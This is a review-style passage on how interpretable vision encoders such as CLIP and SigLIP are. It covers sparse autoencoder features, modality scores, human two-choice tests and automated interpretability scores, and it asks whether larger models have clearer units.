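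Raw entries and SAE features differ little on a measure that uses only each unit's strongest images. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared the similarity of these images with that of random images, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The raw entries averaged 0.113 and the SAE features 0.120. For captions, the SAE features did worse, averaging 0.244 compared with 0.451 for the raw entries. The encoder, the SAE and the model that measured similarity all differed from those in the previous study, but the result suggests that the large gap between raw entries and features in the table is partly due to the score used. The blind ratings are better evidence that people find features easier to interpret.

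Pach and colleagues also found evidence that individual features can affect a model that uses CLIP. LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, wrote love poems about pencils when they raised the value of a pencil feature, even though the input was a blank white image. They repeated the test with 1,000 features, asking LLaVA for one word each time. The similarity between that word and the images that most strongly activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, the similarity averaged 0.283 for correct pairs of images and class names and 0.185 for random pairs.

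### Visual, linguistic and shared features

CLIP puts images and captions in the same space, so one SAE can process both. Yan and colleagues used this to ask whether a feature belongs mainly to images, to text or to both. For feature $j$ and $M$ matching image-caption pairs, the Modality Dominance Score is

$$R_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{z^{\text{image}}_{ij}}{z^{\text{image}}_{ij}+z^{\text{text}}_{ij}}$$

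If a feature's activation is 3 for an image and 1 for its caption, that pair contributes 0.75, while a pair with equal activations contributes 0.5. The team calls a feature visual if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, linguistic if it is more than one standard deviation below, and shared otherwise.

One visual feature responded to repeating patterns of many shapes and colours, which are hard to describe in a caption. A linguistic feature responded to emotional phrasing, such as exclamation marks and the word "terrifying", while the images that activated it had little in common. A shared feature responded to outdoor scenes in both images and text.

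To test these categories, the team removed features and measured the average probability that a simple classifier still gave the original gender label. For images, it fell from 0.834 to 0.785 without the visual features, to 0.828 without the linguistic ones and to 0.815 without random ones. For captions, it fell from 0.709 to 0.639 without the linguistic features and didn't change without the visual ones. The effects are small but in the expected direction.

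A shared feature isn't necessarily multimodal in the way that RN50x4's neurons are. Captions reach the SAE through the text encoder, so a feature that responds to captions about spiders might not respond to a photograph of the word "spider".

The cutoffs also make the categories unsuitable for comparing model sizes. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of features will be visual, 16% linguistic and 68% shared in every model, whatever the average score. Fixed cutoffs, such as 0.4 and 0.6, would allow a comparison. Yan and colleagues tested only ViT-B/32 and DeCLIP, a CLIP variant that also learns from pairs of images and pairs of texts.

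### Results from different encoders

The next table shows results for four encoders. Only the rows from Pach and colleagues use the same measure of interpretability, which is the average monosemanticity score for Matryoshka SAEs, with CLIP's ViT-B used to measure similarity. Raw entries score about 0.48 on this scale.

| Encoder and study | Image encoder (millions of parameters) | Layer | Features | Active per image | Variance explained | Interpretability |
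|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Yan and colleagues | 88 | Image vector | 1,024 | – | – | Similarity of strongest images 0.120 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336, Pach and colleagues | 304 | 11 | 4,096 | 19 | 74.5% | 0.55 |
| | | 17 | 4,096 | 19 | 70.7% | 0.58 |
| | | 22 | 4,096 | 20 | 71.5% | 0.63 |
| | | Image vector | 3,072 | 20 | 74.1% | 0.62 |
| SigLIP SoViT-400m, Pach and colleagues | about 400 | 11 | 4,608 | – | – | 0.50 |
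| | | 16 | 4,608 | – | – | 0.52 |
| | | 21 | 4,608 | – | – | 0.53 |
| | | Image vector | 4,608 | – | – | 0.62 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Zaigrajew and colleagues | 304 | Image vector | 6,144 | about 1,050 | 99.3% | 140 named features |
| | | Image vector | 24,576 | about 1,790 | 99.7% | 121 named features |

CLIP and the larger SigLIP model have the same score for the image vector. SigLIP's middle layers score lower, but SigLIP has 27 layers and ViT-L has 24, so layers with the same number are at different relative depths. Pach and colleagues also took their CLIP activations from the class token, which SigLIP lacks, so the vectors may not be comparable. Differences in training data and loss would also obscure any effect of size.

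The average score varies more with dictionary size than between CLIP and SigLIP. For CLIP's image vector, it rises from 0.59 at an expansion factor of 1 to 0.62 at 4, then falls to 0.54 at 64, a range of 0.08. At any given expansion factor, the two encoders' scores differ by at most 0.04.

The highest scores are even less suitable for comparisons. A feature that activates on only two photographs can score 1.00 if they are nearly identical and below zero if they are unrelated. Larger dictionaries contain more of these rare features, which raises the highest scores and lowers the lowest ones.

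The SAEs from Zaigrajew and colleagues reconstruct the image vector almost perfectly but use far more features for each image. With 6,144 features, about 17% (roughly 1,050) are active, which is more than the 768 entries in the original vector. With 24,576 features, the active share falls to about 7%, but the number of active features rises to about 1,790. The number is a better basis for comparing SAEs than the share because it reflects how much a person has to read.

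To name features, the team compared each feature's direction with the CLIP vectors of words in a fixed vocabulary. A name counted only if the match was strong, no other feature matched the word better, and the word clearly beat the feature's second-best match. When the dictionary size was quadrupled, the number of named features fell from 140 to 121. For a TopK SAE with $k=64$, it stayed at 238. The additional features could represent things without simple names, or several features could now match the same word. In either case, measuring interpretability by the share of features with names would make an encoder with a larger dictionary seem less interpretable.

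The team also trained SAEs on ViT-B/16, where the Matryoshka version again offered the best balance of sparsity and accuracy. They wanted to compare types of SAE rather than encoders, and they reused the settings they had chosen for ViT-L/14, so a difference between the two encoders could come partly from the tuning.

### Separating the encoder from its dictionary

A fixed expansion factor gives wider encoders more features. With a factor of 8, ViT-B/16's image vector gets 4,096 features and ViT-L/14's gets 6,144. Suppose both encoders represented the same 5,000 things. ViT-B's dictionary would have to merge or omit some of them, while ViT-L's could give each its own feature and split a few. ViT-L's features would then seem more specific only because its dictionary was larger.

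Giving both encoders' SAEs the same number of features could create the opposite bias, because if ViT-L represents more things, its SAE would have to merge more of them. A better test would be to train SAEs of several dictionary sizes on each encoder, then compare the encoders at equal dictionary size and at equal reconstruction accuracy. If ViT-L did better in both comparisons, dictionary size would be a less likely explanation for its advantage.

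The reconstruction errors measured in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* could help with the second comparison. A single formula fits them well, explaining at least 99% of their variation in every layer tested:

$$L(f,k)=e^{\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_f\ln f+\gamma\ln k\,\ln f}+e^{\zeta+\eta\ln k}$$

The Greek letters are constants that the program fits separately for each layer. The first term depends on the dictionary size $f$ and the number of active features $k$. The second depends only on $k$, so a larger dictionary can't reduce it. After fitting the formula to each encoder, researchers could hold $k$ constant and find the dictionary size for each encoder that leaves, say, 15% of the variance unexplained. In these ViT-B models, deeper layers generally needed more features or a higher $k$ to reach that level, so the comparison should also use layers at similar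 relative depths.

SAEs also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with different dictionaries. Suppose two SAEs trained on ViT-B share 60% of their features, and an SAE trained on ViT-B shares 50% with one trained on ViT-L. Only the 10-point difference could then be due to differences between the encoders.

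A shared dictionary removes the need to match features afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) proposed this approach in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* to find concepts that different vision models have in common. In a simple version for two encoders, A and B, each has its own matrices, but both use the same list of features. The program computes the feature activations $z$ from A's vector for an image, then uses them to reconstruct both vectors:

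$$L=|x_A-\hat x_A(z)|^2+|x_B-\hat x_B(z)|^2$$

It also does the reverse, starting from B's vector. Feature 500 then has, by design, the same meaning in both encoders but a separate direction in each. If its direction had almost no length in ViT-B but a substantial length in ViT-L, the feature might be one that only the larger encoder represents.

However, this loss favours features that help reconstruct both vectors. A feature for a concept that only ViT-L represents improves just one reconstruction, so the shared dictionary may leave out the features that distinguish the larger model. Training a separate SAE on the part of ViT-L's vector that the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct would help find them.

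## Whether larger models are easier for people to understand

Most of the measures so far, such as the similarity of a unit's strongest images, are indirect measures of human understanding. A more direct test is to show people what a unit responds to and ask them to predict its response to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) introduced such a test for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues later used it to compare nine networks, including two CLIP models, and found no sign that larger ones were easier to understand.

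### The two-choice test

Each trial concerns one unit. In the version that Zimmermann and colleagues used with natural exemplars, it works like this:

1. A program ranks ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs by how strongly they activate the unit.
2. It sets aside the 200 strongest and the 200 weakest. In each group, the 180 most extreme become reference images and the other 20 become test images, enough for 20 different trials.
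3. A participant sees nine strongly activating references on one side of the screen, nine weakly activating ones on the other, and two test images in the middle, one from each group.
4. The participant picks the test image that belongs with the strongly activating references and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

A unit's interpretability score is the share of answers that are correct, and random guessing would score 50%. A model's score is the average over its tested units. To test feature visualisation, the program replaces all 18 reference images with optimised images but keeps photographs as the test images.

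Borowski and colleagues found that people answered correctly 82% (±4 points) of the time with feature visualisations. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural exemplars. This advantage of natural exemplars held across most layers, for experts and lay people, and for units picked by hand or at random. When people saw only one reference image, their accuracy fell to 65% with a feature visualisation, which was again lower than with a natural exemplar.

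The photographs' advantage may come partly from the test images also being photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, its natural exemplars mostly show birds, and so does the correct test image. A participant can match birds with birds without working out that the unit responds to feathers. A high score therefore shows that people can predict a unit's response to certain photographs, but not that they know what causes it.

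### Nine networks and no clear gain from size

Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. For each network, they picked 84 units by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the widest layers wouldn't dominate. Online workers gave more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in total, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

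With natural exemplars, all nine networks scored around 80%, and few of the differences were statistically significant. The most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet. Scores didn't rise with ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, or with how closely a network's decisions resembled people's. The seven convolutional networks, which were also tested with feature visualisations, all scored lower with these than with natural exemplars, and the more accurate ones tended to score lowest.

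Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor larger datasets make individual units easier to understand. Their evidence is stronger against a large improvement than a small one, because they designed the experiment to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. At that level of variation, a single test at the 5% level with 84 units per model has only about a 58% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Correcting for the many pairs of models lowers that chance further.

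The comparison also involves much more than size, because GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in nearly every part of their design. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 are a cleaner pair, since they have the same depth but WideResNet-50 has wider layers. If networks had polysemantic units because they had too few units, the wider network should have been easier to understand, but the team found no practically relevant difference between any of the networks.

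To test the effect of data, the team compared a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels with CLIP versions trained on 400 million captioned pictures. This changed both the training task and the amount of data. The two CLIP image encoders differ in architecture as well as size, since one is a ResNet with 38 million parameters and the other is a transformer with 88 million.

In both CLIP models, later layers were easier to understand than earlier ones, with a strong and highly significant correlation between a layer's position and its score. The other networks mostly lacked this pattern, and the same designs trained on ImageNet had much smaller correlations. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a large dataset may help later layers at the expense of earlier ones. Learning from captions could also be the cause, since captions describe whole scenes and themes rather than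 edges and textures.

This pattern matters when comparing CLIP sizes, because two models could have the same average over all layers even if one had much clearer units near the end. Goh and colleagues found that 76% of the neurons they classified were interpretable, but those neurons were all in the last convolutional layer, so the average over a whole CLIP network would probably be lower.

### Harder trials

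In these trials, all the images come from the most extreme 0.016% at either end of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50 with the same reference images but less extreme test images. They took the strongly activating test image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations.

Even at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply with natural exemplars and nearly to chance with feature visualisations. Activation at that level is still strong, since only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million photographs activate the unit more. Units that were easy to understand at extreme activations weren't reliably easy at lower ones, so the original scores are a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

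The task would be unfair if the harder test images showed something different from the references. The team looked at 15 GoogLeNet units and found that each one's activations had a smooth distribution with a single peak and no separate cluster at the top. They took this as a sign that each unit behaves similarly at all activation levels. But a smooth distribution can include a gradual change in what the unit responds to, like the shift from national symbols to ethnicity in RN50x4's "Ghana" neuron.

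Whatever its cause, the drop limits what we can conclude from an 80% score. In the ResNet-50 classifier that Oikarinen and Weng studied, the 100 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 2% of its effect. Two CLIP models could get the same score on the easy test and still differ in how understandable their units are over the range that most affects their outputs.

### A program in place of the participants

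Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, and most CLIP models have far more units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that takes the same test. The program uses DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike.

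Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two test images, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a test image and a set of references. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p=\sigma\left(\frac{\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]-\big[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big]}{0.16}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The paper describes 0.16 as a multiplier, but it must be a divisor, because with a multiplier of 0.16, similarities between −1 and 1 could never give a probability above 0.66, and the published scores are far higher. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

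An invented trial shows how the formula works:

| Test image | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weakly activating | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The two differences are 0.30 apart, and $\sigma(0.30/0.16)$ is 0.87.

The program's scores closely match people's. Across the units that people had already judged, the correlation was 0.80, and the highest one could expect was about 0.82 because each human score rests on only about 30 answers. Across models and types of trial, the correlation was 0.98. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. When 236 people then took the test, the easy units scored above randomly chosen ones and the hard units below them, as predicted.

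Scoring a whole model on one graphics card takes less than an hour on average, so the team could cover 835 models and more than 70 million units. Model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet ranked first. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

Larger models are often more accurate, but accuracy can also rise without any change in size. When the team trained a single ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, its average interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as its accuracy continued to improve. They suggest that the model first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which later give way to more complicated ones. Longer or better training could therefore produce much of the link between higher accuracy and lower scores, so that link may not mean that size itself makes units harder to understand.

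The results for width also give only weak support to the idea that extra room in a layer helps. Wider layers scored higher, and the correlation was 0.94 when convolutional and linear layers were grouped into five bins by width. Among individual layers, it was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The analysis compares each layer's width with that of other layers in the same network, where the widest layers are often the deepest, so it doesn't test whether a wider network is easier to understand than a narrow one.

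Averages also hide where models differ. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models also have a second group that scores close to 0.5. If clear units score 0.92 and unclear ones 0.55, a model with 95% clear units averages 0.90 and one with 80% averages 0.85, even though the clear units score the same in both. Dravid and colleagues found a similar split in OpenCLIP, where neurons with a match in another network became clearer as model size increased and the rest became less clear. A comparison of CLIP sizes should therefore report the whole distribution of scores.

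### Where the CLIP models rank

Among the nine networks that people had tested, the program ranked CLIP's ResNet-50 second and CLIP's ViT-B/32 last. Size probably doesn't explain why the smaller CLIP model did better. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also ranked above the ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet, so the difference between ResNets and transformers probably matters. Training on captions widened the gap, with CLIP's ResNet ranking above the ImageNet ResNet and CLIP's transformer ranking below the ImageNet transformer.

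The 835 models include several that began as CLIP models of different sizes, such as a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and later fine-tuned on ImageNet. The paper does not report their scores separately. Those scores would provide one of the closest available comparisons of CLIP sizes, although fine-tuning on labelled objects may have changed the units, and the two models take images at different resolutions. Across all 835 models, however, input resolution showed no relationship with the score.

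Running the program on OpenAI's original ResNets would be more informative and would need no participants. But the program compares how pictures look, so it could understate how interpretable multimodal neurons are. A person can easily see what a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" have in common, but a measure of visual similarity may rate them as unrelated. The photographs would also need to include more than ImageNet's animals and objects.

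### Correct answers without useful references

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic problem with the two-choice test, which is that participants can answer correctly by elimination. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one test image shows corn, participants can correctly pick the other image without knowing what the unit responds to.

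To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry little or no information about what the unit responds to. If the test measured only understanding of what activates the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people), both significantly above chance.

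Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 easier to understand than ViT-B/32, with scores of 83% and 80%. However, ResNet-50's baseline is 6.4 points higher. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline from its score, the order reversed, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above.

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction, however. Another common approach assumes that participants truly understand a share $k$ of the units and perform at the baseline $b$ on the rest. The observed score is then $k+(1-k)b$, which gives

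$$k=\frac{\text{score}-b}{1-b}$$

| Model | Score | Baseline | Score minus baseline | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 0.569 |

The two models are practically tied on this measure. Even the subtracted scores differ by less than their likely sampling error, which is roughly 5 points if units vary as much as they did in the pilot. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

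Some of the correct answers at baseline may still be informative, because knowing what suppresses a unit is a kind of understanding, especially for neurons such as RN50x4's Trump neuron, whose activation falls below zero for some topics. But if researchers want to know what a model's units detect, the model's score shouldn't depend on how easy its weakly activating images are to recognise.

The automated score has the same weakness. If the strong references in the invented trial above were uninformative, and both test images had a similarity of 0.35 to them, the differences would be 0.05 and −0.10. The program would still give the correct answer a probability of 0.72. The program could measure the baseline for hundreds of models by repeating the test with references from the middle of the ranking. Colin and colleagues measured the baseline only for the two networks trained on ImageNet, so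 CLIP's human scores remain uncorrected.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. They applied them to SAE features, rather than neurons, from six vision transformers: the supervised classifiers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, and ViT-B versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP.

To choose features that affect how a model classifies pictures, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and found the three features that mattered most to a simple classifier trained on the model's output. Participants then saw a visualisation of a feature, nine natural images as examples of it, and heatmaps of where it responded. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and records how the feature's activation changes.

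In the localisation task, the participant clicks on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

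Suppose 70% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the others scores 0.92, and a click on one hotter than 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of exactly average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

But the expected score for random clicking depends on the heatmap. It is $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, which gives 0.40 rather than 0.5 in this example. Participants might also click on the main object without understanding the feature, and the paper reports no control with uninformative explanations for this task. The new scores are therefore more comparable between models than the old ones in some respects, but their baselines could still vary by model.

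In the second task, participants describe the feature in a short sentence. A CLIP model scores each description's plausibility by measuring how well it fits the parts of the exemplars where the feature responds most. A language model measures how much different people's descriptions agree. The analysis of both tasks covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The table gives the median scores and two checks on the localisation results. One scores the same clicks against heatmaps made with a different method, HSIC. The other keeps only features that also appeared in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

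| Model | Localisation | With HSIC heatmaps | Stable features only | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

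CLIP, SigLIP and the two DINO models scored below the supervised ViT-B on every measure. Using ImageNet for the photographs, the categories and the classifier used to select features may have favoured the supervised models. CLIP's features for written words, public figures or places would seldom be among the most important for telling ImageNet's categories apart.

CLIP and SigLIP have the same design and size here, yet their localisation scores differ by 8.3 points. The gap shrinks to 2.1 points with only stable features and grows to 14.4 with the other heatmaps. Only about half of CLIP's features reappeared in the second SAE, compared with 77% of SigLIP's. Differences in training, or in how researchers extract and score features, can therefore affect results as much as any plausible effect of size.

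The two supervised models, ViT-S and ViT-B, are the only pair that differs mainly in size. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters, and its localisation score is 5.7 points higher. The advantage is similar in both checks, at 4.6 and 6.2 points. People's descriptions also agree somewhat more for ViT-B, but plausibility is nearly the same for both models.

This is the best direct evidence from people that larger models might have clearer features, but the SAEs also differed in size. Colin and colleagues gave each SAE ten times as many features as its input had dimensions, so ViT-S's had 3,840 and ViT-B's had 7,680. The larger SAE may have split broad features into narrower ones that are easier to locate. Retraining ViT-B's SAE with 3,840 features would show whether the advantage comes from the transformer or the SAE's size.

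People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2, rating their confidence in their descriptions at an average of 3.68 out of 5, although DINOv2 had the lowest scores for localisation and agreement. A researcher who judges a large CLIP model by whether its features seem to make sense could be misled in the same way.

### What predicted interpretability

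The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\dfrac{\sum_i|x_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}}{\sqrt n-1}$$

A four-pixel heatmap of (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The index does not depend on where the active pixels are, so two neighbouring pixels score the same as two in opposite corners.

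Across the six models, locality correlated strongly with localisation (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the correlation with localisation, because random clicks score lower on concentrated heatmaps, which puts local features at a disadvantage. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, also fits the pattern, scoring 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localisation.

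Models were also more interpretable if they grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Interpretability had a correlation of about 0.85 with this kind of agreement on one dataset but only 0.6 to 0.7 on another, where the correlations weren't significant. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as which of two butterflies a third more closely resembles, didn't predict interpretability.

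Colin and colleagues tested only six models, which is too few to support their further conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be significant, and theirs between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found a similar correlation, about −0.5, across 835 models. Both studies are therefore compatible with a moderate tendency for better classifiers to be harder to understand.

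Locality would be easy to measure in CLIP models of several sizes because it requires no participants. But it has predicted interpretability only among transformers of mostly the same size, so we don't know whether it also explains differences between a ViT-B and a ViT-L.

### What each study varied

| Study | Models | What differed between them | Contrastive models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 9 networks, 6.8 to 89 million parameters | Size, design, training data and task, often together | CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B/32 |
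| Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (automated) | 835 networks | The same, plus training method and input resolution | The same two, plus CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 vision transformers | Mainly training method, with one pair of sizes | CLIP and SigLIP, both ViT-B/16 |

Neither human study compares CLIP models of different sizes with everything else held fixed. The largest network that people judged in either study has only 89 million parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues thought more models were unlikely to change their conclusion much, but applying it to large CLIP models is an extrapolation.

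The LAION-2B versions of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 would be a good first pair to test. If units vary as much as in the pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 140 units per model. A limited budget would be better spent on more units than on more answers per unit, although in a pilot by Colin and colleagues, estimates from 30 fully tested units were about twice as stable as estimates from 80 units with three answers each. Each model would also need its own baseline, measured with uninformative references and the same instructions to participants. Otherwise, a difference in how easily people can eliminate the wrong image could be mistaken for an effect of model size.
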